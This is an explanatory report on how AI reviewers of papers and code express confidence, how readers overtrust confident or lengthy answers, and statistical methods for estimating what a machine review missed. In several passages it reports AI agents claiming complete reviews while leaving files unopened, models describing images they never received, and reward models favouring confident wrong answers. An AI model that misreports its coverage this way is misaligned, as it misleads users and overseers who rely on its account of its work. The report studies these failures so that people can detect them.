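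Researchers might be able to use planted errors to train a model to estimate its coverage. The model would review a paper containing a known set of errors and state what share of them it thought it had found. The reward would include a Brier-style penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated share and the true one. If the model had found 45% of the errors, the penalty would be 0.0025 for stating 50% and about 0.30 for claiming to have found everything. None of the studies above tried this, and the estimates would be reliable for ordinary papers only if the planted errors were about as hard to find as natural ones.

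### What developers ask for and what they publish

Developers already ask their models to be honest about uncertainty. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge when it is uncertain or doesn't know something, where relevant, and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. Anthropic also expects Claude to be honest about what it did and didn't do in its work.

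OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, tells them to express uncertainty when that uncertainty would affect what the user does. The February 2025 version ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

Fein and colleagues used the same ranking, apart from "no answer", and all five of their reward models put the last two in the wrong order. A developer who used one of these reward models in training would reward the trained model for breaking the written rule.

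Honesty about the work done is the most relevant of these requests for reviews, and models often fail to meet it. The agents that Smyth and colleagues tested usually didn't disclose that they had left files unopened.

Users can't easily check how well calibrated a new model is, because developers seldom publish the figures. GPT-4's technical report included calibration curves. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists later reports, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Llama 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4.1. None of the listed reports contains a calibration metric, though some give accuracy on factual questions.

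Hu and colleagues say they covered every major release, but their list, published in November 2026, leaves out several newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Developers may also measure calibration without publishing the results. Hu and colleagues want every benchmark result to include a calibration measure, such as the ECE or the Brier score. They also want developers to publish calibration curves again, so that people can see how much the later stages of training have worsened calibration.

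## How do readers respond to confident and lengthy answers?

People tend to trust an answer more when it is long, fluent or free of hedges, even when these qualities don't make it more likely to be right. Access to an AI system can also make people much less willing to say they don't know something. Most of the experiments below used short factual questions, so applying their results to reviews takes some inference.

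### Can readers tell which answers are right?

Steyvers and colleagues gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a language model's answer to each one. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, an older Google model, answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 participants read the model's ordinary explanation and estimated the probability that its answer was right.

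The participants never saw the model's internal confidence. For the exam questions, the researchers calculated it from the probabilities of the answer letters. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true".

They then used two measures to compare the readers' estimates with the model's internal confidence. The calibration gap is the difference in ECE, and the discrimination gap is the difference in AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

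| Model and questions | Answers right | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of the readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but readers of the explanations did only slightly better than guessing. For all three models, the readers' estimates were also less well calibrated than the model's internal confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated how often the models were right.

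The choice of questions may partly explain that overestimate. The researchers spread the questions across levels of model confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Someone used to a chatbot that gets most questions right would naturally overestimate accuracy on this set. But this can't explain the discrimination gap, which depends only on the rank order of the estimates.

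Participants who thought they knew a topic were no better at telling the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, those who expected to get more than half of a topic's questions right had an average AUROC of 0.60, and the others had 0.58, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves after reading the model's answer, and they chose the same answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

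### Length and fluency

For the second experiment, the models wrote nine versions of the explanation for each answer, combining three levels of certainty ("sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure") with three lengths. The long versions typically had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model. The shortest gave only the answer and the level of certainty, in about nine words.

People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in answers with short ones, and least confident in answers with none. But the long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC, which measures this ability and is 0.5 at chance, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

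Steyvers and colleagues think the participants read the explanations superficially and used length as a cue to accuracy. Many participants also lacked the knowledge to check the reasoning. An author reading a comment on their own paper is in a better position, since a longer comment may give them more to check.

Length seems to impress readers of reviews too. Steyvers and colleagues cite a peer-review experiment by Goldberg and others in which people found longer reviews more persuasive and informative even when the information was the same. So length alone could partly explain why respondents in the AAAI-26 survey rated the AI reviews as more thorough.

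Fluency can have a similar effect. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, communication scientists there found that users rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. The users may still have considered accuracy, marking the first system down for its errors and up for its style by about the same amount. Even then, a developer could have raised the ratings as much by improving the style as by removing the errors.

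A conversational manner also increases trust. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The more conversational a chatbot was, the less its users held the common belief that machines lack intuition and judgement, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Giving users a way to verify the answers made them more sceptical, which is more useful if they doubt the wrong answers rather than all answers.

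### Strong wording in several languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, measured how often strongly worded answers are wrong and how often people rely on them. GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models answered 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages. Examples in each prompt led the models to add a phrase such as "I think" or "I am 100% sure". Native or advanced speakers rated the strength of GPT-4o's phrases, and classifiers trained on those ratings labelled the Llama models' phrases.

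To measure reliance, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in their other language. They saw only the start of the AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
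| Strongly worded answers that were wrong, GPT-4o | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| The same, Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 43% | 66% | 53% |
| The same, Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |
| People's reliance on strongly worded answers | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Estimated reliance on wrong answers, GPT-4o | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

In Mandarin, 18% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, but the researchers didn't test how much readers relied on the answers because the models hardly ever hedged in that language. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong wording. For the Llama models, strong wording made no significant difference to accuracy, so readers couldn't use it to judge whether an answer was right.

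The last row multiplies GPT-4o's error rate by people's reliance. For English, that is 0.113 × 0.663, or about 7.5%. This is a rough estimate because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography questions. It also assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often. Participants never saw the answers, so they had little way to rely on the right ones more often.

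Rathi and colleagues emphasise that the estimate for Japanese is about 1.6 times the one for English. More of that difference comes from the model than from its readers, because GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong 1.3 times as often in Japanese as in English, while people relied on strong wording 1.2 times as often.

These models are all from 2024, and the newest models make fewer mistakes on questions of this kind. The result about readers is less likely to be out of date. Models seldom add phrases about certainty unless prompted, and people rely on plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones. In a review, a plain "The control group is too small" may therefore be at least as convincing as "The control group is definitely too small".

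### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

A reader who is uncertain can also decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how AI advice affects this choice in five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants could ask an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had chosen questions that this model nearly always got wrong, and they didn't tell participants which model it was.

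In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with saved answers. This time, people declined 44% of the time without AI and 3% with it.

In the other three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". In the fourth study, the AI's answer appeared automatically. The table shows percentages of all questions, first without AI and then, after the arrow, with AI.

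| Study | Payment for accuracy | "I don't know" | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17 → 1 | 28 → 10 |
| 2 | Yes | 21 → 2 | 33 → 17 |
| 3, with reminders of the payment | No | 32 → 2 | 28 → 11 |
| 3, with reminders of the payment | Yes | 41 → 8 | 27 → 16 |
| 4, with automatic advice | No | 35 → 1 | 27 → 7 |
| 4, with automatic advice | Yes | 39 → 7 | 27 → 14 |

Without payment, people who had AI advice gave about a third as many right answers as people who didn't. Some of them must have replaced a right answer with the AI's wrong one, or they would have done about as well as the group without AI.

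Only the second study measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without payment, average confidence was 29.6 among people without AI and 75.9 among people with it. If the scale is read as a percentage, people without AI were almost perfectly calibrated on average, since 28% of their answers were right, while people with AI were overconfident by about 66 points. With payment, average confidence among people with AI was little different, at 73.5.

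People can also be overconfident without AI. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a trial of 30 difficult two-option questions in which participants were right 47% of the time but 64% confident on average. On the film questions, unusually, participants seem to have realized how little they knew.

Paying for accuracy helped somewhat. People asked for advice less often (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 in the second study, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the third), and the share of right answers among those with AI rose by 5 to 7 points. But they still answered far too often, given that answering made money on average only when the chance of being right was above 50%. Based on the second study's figures, an average participant would have lost about 8 cents over the six questions without AI and about 38 cents with it.

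Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The tool was unreliable on these questions, but relying on it may still have been sensible, because participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions it would fail. Newer models such as GPT-5.5 often got five of the six questions right, so someone used to such a model would have had good reason to take its advice. The experiments therefore show that people who receive a wrong answer often fail to notice and become much more confident anyway, but not that people trust AI too much in general.

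The researchers also suggest that fluent answers lead people to feel they know enough with less information. However, they didn't vary the fluency, and the model had instructions to answer briefly. Any answer might have had the same effect, even if it wasn't fluent.

### The costs of too much hedging

Models might mislead readers less if they hedged more. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, hedging helped when it matched the model's internal confidence. The researchers kept only the cases from their second experiment where the wording happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low internal confidence. In those cases, the calibration gap was much smaller than with ordinary explanations for all three models, and the discrimination gap was smaller too.

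The selection was made afterwards, so nobody in the experiment used a model that always hedged appropriately. Such a model might work better than the simulation, because readers could learn that its hedges are informative. However, the readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. They could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. An author who doubts a review comment, by contrast, can usually check it against the paper.

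When hedges don't depend on accuracy, they reduce trust in right and wrong answers alike. In the full second experiment, the wording was unrelated to the model's confidence, and readers' AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 with ordinary explanations in the first experiment. The comparison is rough because the two experiments had different participants, but random hedging didn't help. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, a mistaken hedge made people rate a correct statement as much less likely to be correct.

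For a review, this could mean losing valid comments. Suppose the review described earlier, which makes ten comments, nine of them right, on a document with 20 problems, begins every comment with "I may be wrong, but". If the author responds by ignoring three comments at random, an average of 2.7 valid ones are lost. The author then learns of 6.3 problems instead of nine, so the review's effective coverage falls from 45% to about 32%, while the author avoids an average of only 0.3 false alarms. The hedges also cast doubt on comments that are mostly right, when the main uncertainty is about what the review has missed.

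Readers can also start to discount hedges when they are frequent. In Japanese, 59% of the phrases that GPT-4o added were weak ones such as "I think", which fits how Japanese speakers normally write. The bilingual participants were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on one in English, presumably because they took many of the Japanese hedges as politeness or habit. If a model hedged every sentence in English, its regular users might learn to ignore its hedges too.

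Readers react to confidence in different ways. In an experiment with 24 participants reported by Aalborg University, confident answers increased trust overall, but some participants became suspicious when the chatbot was too assertive, and one said that "I'm not sure" felt honest. Rathi and colleagues cite an experiment by Xu, Song and Lee in which medium levels of expressed uncertainty increased trust. A few well-placed hedges might therefore make a review more convincing as well as more accurate.

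People may also resist a confident AI when it accuses someone. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants saw statements that an AI had labelled truthful or deceptive, at five levels of confidence. As the title indicates, they wrongly rejected confident accusations of lying. A review comment that points out a mistake is a much milder accusation, but some of the negative votes on OpenAIReview's comments also came from authors who had dismissed points that seemed correct. A confident tone could therefore make readers trust a review too much overall while still failing to convince them of its most unwelcome comments.

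### What carries over to reviews

The effects of length and plain wording probably carry over to the comments in a review, since each comment is a statement that the reader can believe or doubt. It is less clear what these experiments imply about the problems a review misses. In the film experiments, participants who remembered the film could reject the wrong answer shown on the screen, but when a review misses a coding error, the reader has no statement to reject.

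For an author, the nearest equivalent to declining to answer is continuing to look for problems. An author who is unsure whether the statistics are sound has a reason to check them. If a review reduces that doubt as much as the AI's advice did in the film experiments, the author may stop checking too early. Steyvers, Rathi and Marcoccia didn't measure how long people kept looking for problems, so this is a conjecture based on their results.

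The harm would depend on how good the review is. Let c be the review's coverage and h the share of problems the author would find alone. Let s be the share of the author's usual searching that continues after reading the review, so that s is 1 for an author who searches as hard as ever and 0 for one who stops. If the author is equally likely to find the problems that the review reports and those that it misses, then:

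Share of problems found = c + (1 − c) × h × s

Suppose the author would find six of the 20 problems alone, or 30%, about the same share as the human reviewers in the BMJ trial. If a review identifies nine (45%), an author who keeps searching will know of about 12. An author who stops will miss about three of those, but will still know of more problems than they would have found without the review.

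Now suppose the review covers only 12% of the problems, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's reviews of astrophysics papers did with a one-sentence prompt. An author who keeps searching ends up with about eight problems, but one who stops has only two or three. If the review cuts the author's searching by more than about a third, the author does worse than with no review.

The formula probably understates what authors lose when they stop searching, because they would miss points that people notice and models tend to overlook, such as those about novelty and scope. Authors also have more at stake than 10 cents a question, which should make them more careful, but payment closed only part of the gap in the film experiments.

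An experiment could directly measure how much less readers search for errors after reading a machine review. Two groups would check the same document with planted errors, but one group would first read a machine review that reports half of them. The researchers would then compare how many of the unreported errors each group found.

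## How can a user tell how much a machine review has missed?

A user can't tell from the review alone, but can estimate what it missed by planting errors in a copy of the document, comparing two independent reviews, or reading a random sample of the passages that drew no comment. All three methods take more work than reading the review, and they give only a wide range. Signs in the review's text take only minutes to check and can show that the model hardly used the document, but they can't show whether it found half of the problems or nearly all of them.

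### Signs in the text

The clearest warning is a comment on material the model never received, such as praise for the trend in Figure 3 when the author pasted in the paper's text without its figures. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested leading models with questions about images but without the images. All of the models often described an image anyway, without expressing doubt, and in one set of tests most of them did so at least 90% of the time.

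To use this sign, a user has to know what the model received, which isn't always the whole file. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (Ghosh, Saim and Jiang, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's coding agent Codex reads a paper, by default it passes the model only about 10,000 tokens of a command's output. If the output is longer, Codex keeps the beginning and the end and replaces the middle with a note of how many tokens it removed. The model then has to request the rest, and it may skip some sections. A typical conference paper has about 20,000 tokens, so the first reading could leave out half of it.

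Quotations are also quick to check, because a user can search the document for each one. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses whether a paper's contributions are new, does this automatically. It compares the words of each quotation with the source, allowing for small differences. If it can't locate the quotation supporting a finding that an earlier paper undercuts a contribution, it withdraws the finding.

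However, an exact quotation can still fail to support the comment. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) examined medical answers in which models backed their claims with word-for-word quotations. A judge model assessed the claims that had at least one exact quotation. Under a strict standard, it rated the quotations as supporting 36% of GPT-4.1-mini's claims, 62% of GPT-5.4-mini's and 79% of GPT-5-mini's. Under a lenient standard, it rated between 87% and nearly 100% as supported.

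In one of the reviews that Kim and colleagues collected, Claude Opus 4.5 complained that a paper on air pollution did not correct for a known bias in climate models. It quoted a real sentence from the paper, but the paper did make the correction, with its own equation and seven lines of explanation, in a part that the comment didn't mention. Of the 260 remarks that scientists in the study wrote on weaknesses of the AI reviews, 37 were about this kind of mistake, where the AI reports something missing that the paper contains. Such mistakes also suggest gaps in coverage, because a model that has lost track of a section has probably not checked it for errors.

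Software can't yet do all of this checking reliably. In *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a language model inserted unsupported statements into human-written reviews. Four specialised fact-checking programs did barely better than chance at identifying the reviews that contained them, partly because they confused unsupported statements with fair criticism.

Comments that don't refer to a specific passage are a weaker sign that a review has missed problems. "The paper needs more baselines" would fit thousands of papers, so it is no evidence that the model used the one under review. But none of the studies discussed here measured whether reviews full of such comments miss more. Specific comments don't show that a review has missed little, since a model can refer to the right passage and misdiagnose the problem there.

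A machine review can still miss most of the important points when nearly all its comments are good. Kim and colleagues turned 78 of their papers into a benchmark, on which 94% of GPT-5.4's comments were correct, significant and well supported. Yet it raised only 27% of the human reviewers' points that met the same standard. Part of the reason was a limit of five comments per paper. When the researchers raised the limit to 15, the share rose to 42% and the comments were just as good. A user should therefore check that the prompt doesn't limit the number of comments.

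A user can no longer identify a careless machine review by checking whether most of its comments are on the opening pages, because current models do nearly the reverse. Ghosh and colleagues had four recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, review new conference papers with appendices of at least 15 pages. On the newest set of papers, 62% of the weaknesses the models raised drew at least partly on the appendix, compared with 8.4% in human reviews written from 2020 to 2023. The models almost never criticised the opening pages, where authors explain the problem and why it matters.

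Those percentages are approximate because language models traced each criticism to its section, but the difference is far too large to be a sorting error. Comments clustered on the opening pages are now unusual enough to suggest that the model received only part of the file. However, comments that reach page 30 don't show that the review covered everything before it, and a lack of comments on the paper's motivation is no reason to think the motivation is sound.

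Finally, a review may give no account of what the model left unchecked. Smyth and colleagues found that in 622 (63%) of the 988 reviews that admitted no gap, the agent had left at least one file unopened. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. If the reviewer was an agent, its log of opened files is much better evidence of what it read than its own account.

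### Planting errors in a copy

A user can directly estimate a review's coverage, the share of errors it finds, by planting errors. The user copies the document, adds 20 mistakes, keeps a list of them, and gives the copy to the same model with the same prompt. If the review finds 12 of the 20, its coverage of the planted errors is 60%.

With only 20 planted errors, luck has a large effect on the result. If the review finds 12 of them, the 95% Wilson score interval for the share of errors it catches is 39% to 78%. Planting 80 errors and finding 48 would narrow the interval to between 49% and 70%, so using four times as many errors only roughly halves the uncertainty.

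Suppose the review also reports 9 real problems. If the model finds real problems at the same rate as planted ones, the document has about 9/0.6 = 15 real problems, and the review has missed about 6. At the two ends of the interval, the total would be about 12 or 23, so the review could have missed anywhere from 3 to 14. Even this range is too narrow, because it ignores the role of chance in how many real problems the review found.

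The estimate holds only if all nine comments describe real problems. If three are false alarms, it falls from 15 problems to 6/0.6 = 10, so the user has to check the comments before doing the division.

The choice of errors to plant matters more than the arithmetic. Zubeldia and colleagues found that detection generally rises with the severity of an error, so a user who plants only blatant mistakes will overestimate coverage. The table shows some changes a user could copy, the first four from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* and the deletions from Litvak.

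| Kind of error | Original | Planted version |
|---|---|---|
| Number that no longer matches the results | a 2.25× speed-up | a 2.5× speed-up |
| Statistical claim that contradicts itself | "significantly outperforms the baseline" | the same, with "(p = 0.08)" added |
| Overstated claim | "performs comparably to prior methods" | "consistently surpasses all prior methods" |
| Reversed trend | accuracy rises with model size | accuracy falls beyond a certain size |
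| Deleted method | a sentence explaining how the authors calculated their main measure | nothing |
| Deleted step | a statistical transformation that the analysis requires | nothing |

An author who keeps old drafts can also test the review by putting back mistakes that colleagues caught in an earlier version. These mistakes really occurred in this kind of document, but they may still be easier to find than average, since someone did catch them.

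It is worth scoring deletions separately, because models find them so much harder than contradictions. The figures for a single kind of error will be very rough, though. If the review misses all five planted deletions, the user can conclude only that it probably catches fewer than 45% of such deletions. (If it caught 45%, it would miss five in a row about 5% of the time.)

Twenty extra errors may also push real problems off a short list of comments. The user can avoid this by spreading the errors over five copies, and should then apply the resulting coverage to the review of the unaltered document. Using the unaltered document's review also removes the risk of correcting the wrong file and sending out a paper with planted mistakes.

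### Comparing two reviews

The user can also estimate the number of missed problems without planting any, by comparing two independent reviews. Suppose reviewer A finds 12 problems, reviewer B finds 10, and 6 of these were found by both. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different problems.

| | B found it | B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A found it | 6 | 6 |
| A missed it | 4 | unknown |

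A's findings work like planted errors for testing B. B found 6 of the 12 problems that A found, or half. If B is equally good at finding the problems that A missed, then the 4 it found are half of those, and neither A nor B found the other 4. That makes 20 problems in all.

The general formula is just as short. Let N be the unknown number of problems, p the chance that A finds any one of them, and q the chance that B does. On average:

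A's findings: a = pN

B's findings: b = qN

Shared findings, if A and B are independent: c = pqN

Multiplying the first two gives ab = pqN². Dividing by c leaves N, so:

N = ab/c = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The mathematician George Pólya proposed this formula for proofreaders in 1975 (Klazar, 2025, *Cardinalities in proofreading*). The method is much older. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces it to an 1896 estimate of the number of fish migrating into a Danish fjord. Biologists catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates its use in software inspection to 1992. Inspection teams use it to decide whether a document needs another inspection before it goes to the next stage.

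The estimate changes a lot if one comment moves from one group to another. With 5 shared problems instead of 6, it rises from 20 to 24, and with 7 it falls to about 17. So the user has to decide carefully whether two comments make the same point. Two comments on the same table don't count as shared unless they identify the same fault. If the reviewers share nothing, the formula divides by zero. A version by the statistician Douglas Chapman avoids this:

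N = (a + 1)(b + 1)/(c + 1) − 1

For the example, Chapman's estimator gives 13 × 11 / 7 − 1, or about 19. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) compared six estimators in simulated code inspections, varying the inspectors' skill and the difficulty of the defects. Chapman's was the best for deciding whether to reinspect a document, and following it worked better than never reinspecting.

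False comments inflate the estimate, because each one adds to a reviewer's total and is unlikely to match anything in the other review. If B had also made five false comments, the estimate would be 12 × 15 / 6 = 30. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) points out that biologists have the same problem when a laboratory error creates a "ghost" animal that nobody can recapture.

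### Why the overlap estimate is usually too low

The formula assumes that B is equally likely to find a problem whether or not A found it. In practice, some problems are easier for everyone to find. Suppose a document has 40 problems. Ten are easy, and each reviewer finds 90% of them. The other 30 are hard, and each reviewer finds 10% of them. Each reviewer then finds 9 + 3 = 12 problems on average. They share about 8.1 of the easy ones and 0.3 of the hard ones, or 8.4 in total. The formula gives 12 × 12 / 8.4, or about 17, which is less than half the true number.

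This estimate leaves out problems that neither reviewer can detect. If the document in the first example had another 20 omissions that both models always miss, A would still find 12 and B 10, with 6 in common. The estimate would still be 20, but the true total would be 40, and a user could not tell this from the two reviews.

Software researchers have reported for decades that capture-recapture underestimates the number of remaining faults. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, found that this happens because inspections don't fully meet the method's assumptions. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concluded that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the underestimate was substantial. El-Emam and Laitenberger's more favourable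 result concerns the decision whether to reinspect, which can be right even when the estimated number of faults is wrong.

AI reviewers probably make the bias worse. Kim and colleagues paired comments from different reviews of the same paper. The two comments made the same criticism in 20.9% of pairs from two AI reviewers, 5.1% of pairs from a human and an AI, and 3.4% of pairs from two humans. Some of the agreement between AI reviewers may come from models correctly finding the same major faults, but the overlap formula doesn't distinguish this from shared blind spots.

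Zubeldia and colleagues' results allow a rough test of the formula, because the true number of errors is known. Their own system, Skepthical, caught 125 of the 177 errors planted in astrophysics papers, and Claude Code with the long prompt caught 108. If the two systems were independent, about 76 errors would have been caught by both. The correlation of 0.27 between them implies that both caught about 87, so the formula would give 125 × 108 / 87, or about 155 errors, compared with the true 177.

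That total is only 12% too low, but it produces a much larger error in the number missed, which is what the user wants to know. The two systems together caught about 146 errors, so a user would conclude that about nine remained, when the true number was about 31. A correlation of 0.27 is also near the bottom of the range in that study.

A user can estimate how many faults a review missed by comparing the results of two checks that work in different ways. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, put faults into 140 small scientific data tables and checked them with a program that applied rules written from the data's documentation and with GPT-5.6 Terra, which read each table four times. The program flagged 92 of the faulty tables and the model flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, so 45 were flagged by both. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives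 an estimated total of 92 × 65 / 45, or about 133, close to the true 140. A user would have expected 21 missed faults when there were 28.

This was partly luck. The model never flagged a table with duplicated rows or a shuffled column, but it caught mixed units and swapped columns that the program missed, so dependence in one direction partly cancelled dependence in the other. Still, the best partner for an AI review is probably a knowledgeable person or a program that recomputes the numbers, rather than another general-purpose model. If only another model is available, the user should treat the overlap estimate as a minimum.

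### Sampling the passages that drew no comment

A user can also look for missed problems in the places where the review found none. Lawyers do this when one side in a court case must hand over all relevant documents from a large collection. They call it elusion testing because it measures how many relevant documents eluded the search.

In a US patent case about a portable neck fan, the two sides disagreed about whether they had produced all the relevant emails. The law firm Sidley explains that one side had to review a random sample of the "null set", meaning the documents that matched no search term and those that reviewers had judged not relevant. According to the decision on FindLaw, the purpose was to ensure that no relevant documents remained in that set.

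A machine review has a null set too, made up of the passages with no comment. Suppose a user picks 60 of them at random, checks them carefully and finds no problem. If 5% of the unflagged passages contained a problem, the chance of picking 60 clean ones would be:

0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046, or about 4.6%

So the rate is probably below 5%. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean passages (here, 3/60 = 5%).

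A rate below 5% may still leave many problems. A document with 300 unflagged passages could contain up to 15 missed problems, and if the review had found nine, its coverage could be as low as 9/24, or about 38%. The same sample of 60 passages is much more informative in a short document, because it covers most of the text. If there are only 90 unflagged passages and the 60 sampled are clean, at most two of the other 30 probably contain a problem.

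Now suppose three of the 60 passages contain a problem. The estimated rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 1.7% to 13.7%. In a document with 300 unflagged passages, the review would have missed about 15 problems, though anywhere from 5 to 41 would be plausible. If it found nine, it would have caught about 38% of all the problems, with a range of 18% to 64%.

Lawyers reduce this uncertainty with much larger samples. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, published by ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, gives an example in which a team checks 1,078 discarded documents and finds three relevant ones. This implies that between 0.06% and 0.81% of the discard pile is relevant, or 60 to 810 documents. The estimated share of all relevant documents that the review found still ranges from 83% to 99%.

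The method also depends on how good the checker is. A lawyer can usually tell whether an email is relevant by reading it, but a reader can study a flawed statistical passage and notice nothing. Suppose the checker notices 30% of the problems, about the same share as the human reviewers in the BMJ trial. If that checker found no problems in sixty passages, the user could conclude only that the true rate is probably below about 16%.

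Checking only the unflagged passages can also make coverage look too high. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends also sampling the documents marked as relevant, because wrongly marked documents inflate the number found. For a machine review, this means checking some of its comments too.

Sampling single passages is good at finding problems within one passage. It will rarely reveal a conflict between page 4 and page 44 unless the checker looks up what each passage depends on. It can also overlook omissions, which the user can look for with a list of what such a document should contain. But sampling is the only one of these methods that can find a kind of problem that no model detects and nobody thought to plant.

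### Running the review again

Running the same review again is easy, but studies disagree about how much it helps. Dong measured this on short Python programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5. The defective programs had passed the tests the model could see but failed a hidden set, so they were harder than average to catch. Dong had GPT-5.6 Terra read each program eight times and counted a program as flagged if any reading found a fault serious enough to block it. Dong then pooled these readings with eight by Claude Haiku 4.5 and four by GPT-6 Astra.

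| Readings | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Share of flagged programs that were defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.7% | about 4.5% | 22% |
| Eight by GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.0% | 16.0% | 18% |
| Twenty by three models | 48.2% | 36.0% | 14% |

The last column applies these rates to all 110 defective and 910 correct programs in the collection. Eight readings nearly tripled coverage, but they also meant that more than four out of five flagged programs passed every test. Twenty readings found almost half of the defective programs and flagged more than a third of the correct ones. (The 4.5% isn't a reported figure, but it follows from the ratio Dong gives between the gains and the added false alarms.)

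"Correct" here means that a program passed the hidden tests, so some of those flags may point to real faults. The tests also affect the coverage figures. The first three auditor models didn't flag 57 of the defective programs in any reading. Two model raters judged that for 44 of these, the written instructions didn't specify what the program should do in the case the hidden test checked. A careful human reader might have missed those as well, so 30% coverage on these programs doesn't imply 30% on ordinary code.

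Litvak, by contrast, found no additional errors when he reran the general-purpose models. His repeated runs may have been too similar to add anything, because he didn't vary the temperature, a setting in many models that controls how much their output varies from run to run. Dong's system ran Claude Haiku 4.5 at a temperature of zero, and its verdict changed between readings on only 3 of the 110 defective programs. Eight readings found just two more of these programs than one reading did. GPT-5.6 Terra ran without that setting and varied much more. Dong warns that the comparison can't separate the effect of temperature from that of the model.

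The tasks also left different amounts of room for improvement. Litvak's best system caught 71% of the errors, while Dong's auditor started at 11%. Litvak's result doesn't fit a 2025 study by Son and colleagues, cited by Dong, in which repeated runs on scientific manuscripts rarely rediscovered the same errors.

A user can judge whether another run is worthwhile by counting the problems that only one run found. If S problems appeared in exactly one of K runs, the last run added S/K problems on average. For Dong's eight readings, S was 17, so the last reading added about two defective programs, or 1.9% of the total. If three runs of a review produce six valid comments that each appear in only one run, each run is still adding about two, and a fourth is probably worthwhile. If S is zero, more runs of the same model with the same settings will probably be a waste of time.

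A review may be far from complete even when new runs add nothing. After eight readings, Claude Haiku 4.5 was finding almost nothing new, but it had flagged only 17% of the defective programs. Repetition can show the limit of what one model finds with one prompt, but not how many problems it misses.

Changing the question may help more than repeating it. Dong added one sentence to the auditor's rules, telling it to find what the visible tests did not cover. In a single reading of 56 defective programs, the number flagged rose from 10 to 25, though flags on correct code probably rose too. Reading the comments that the model labels minor can also help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked a fault as serious in only 4 of the 110 defective programs, but it reported some kind of fault in 59% of them and in 34% of the correct ones.

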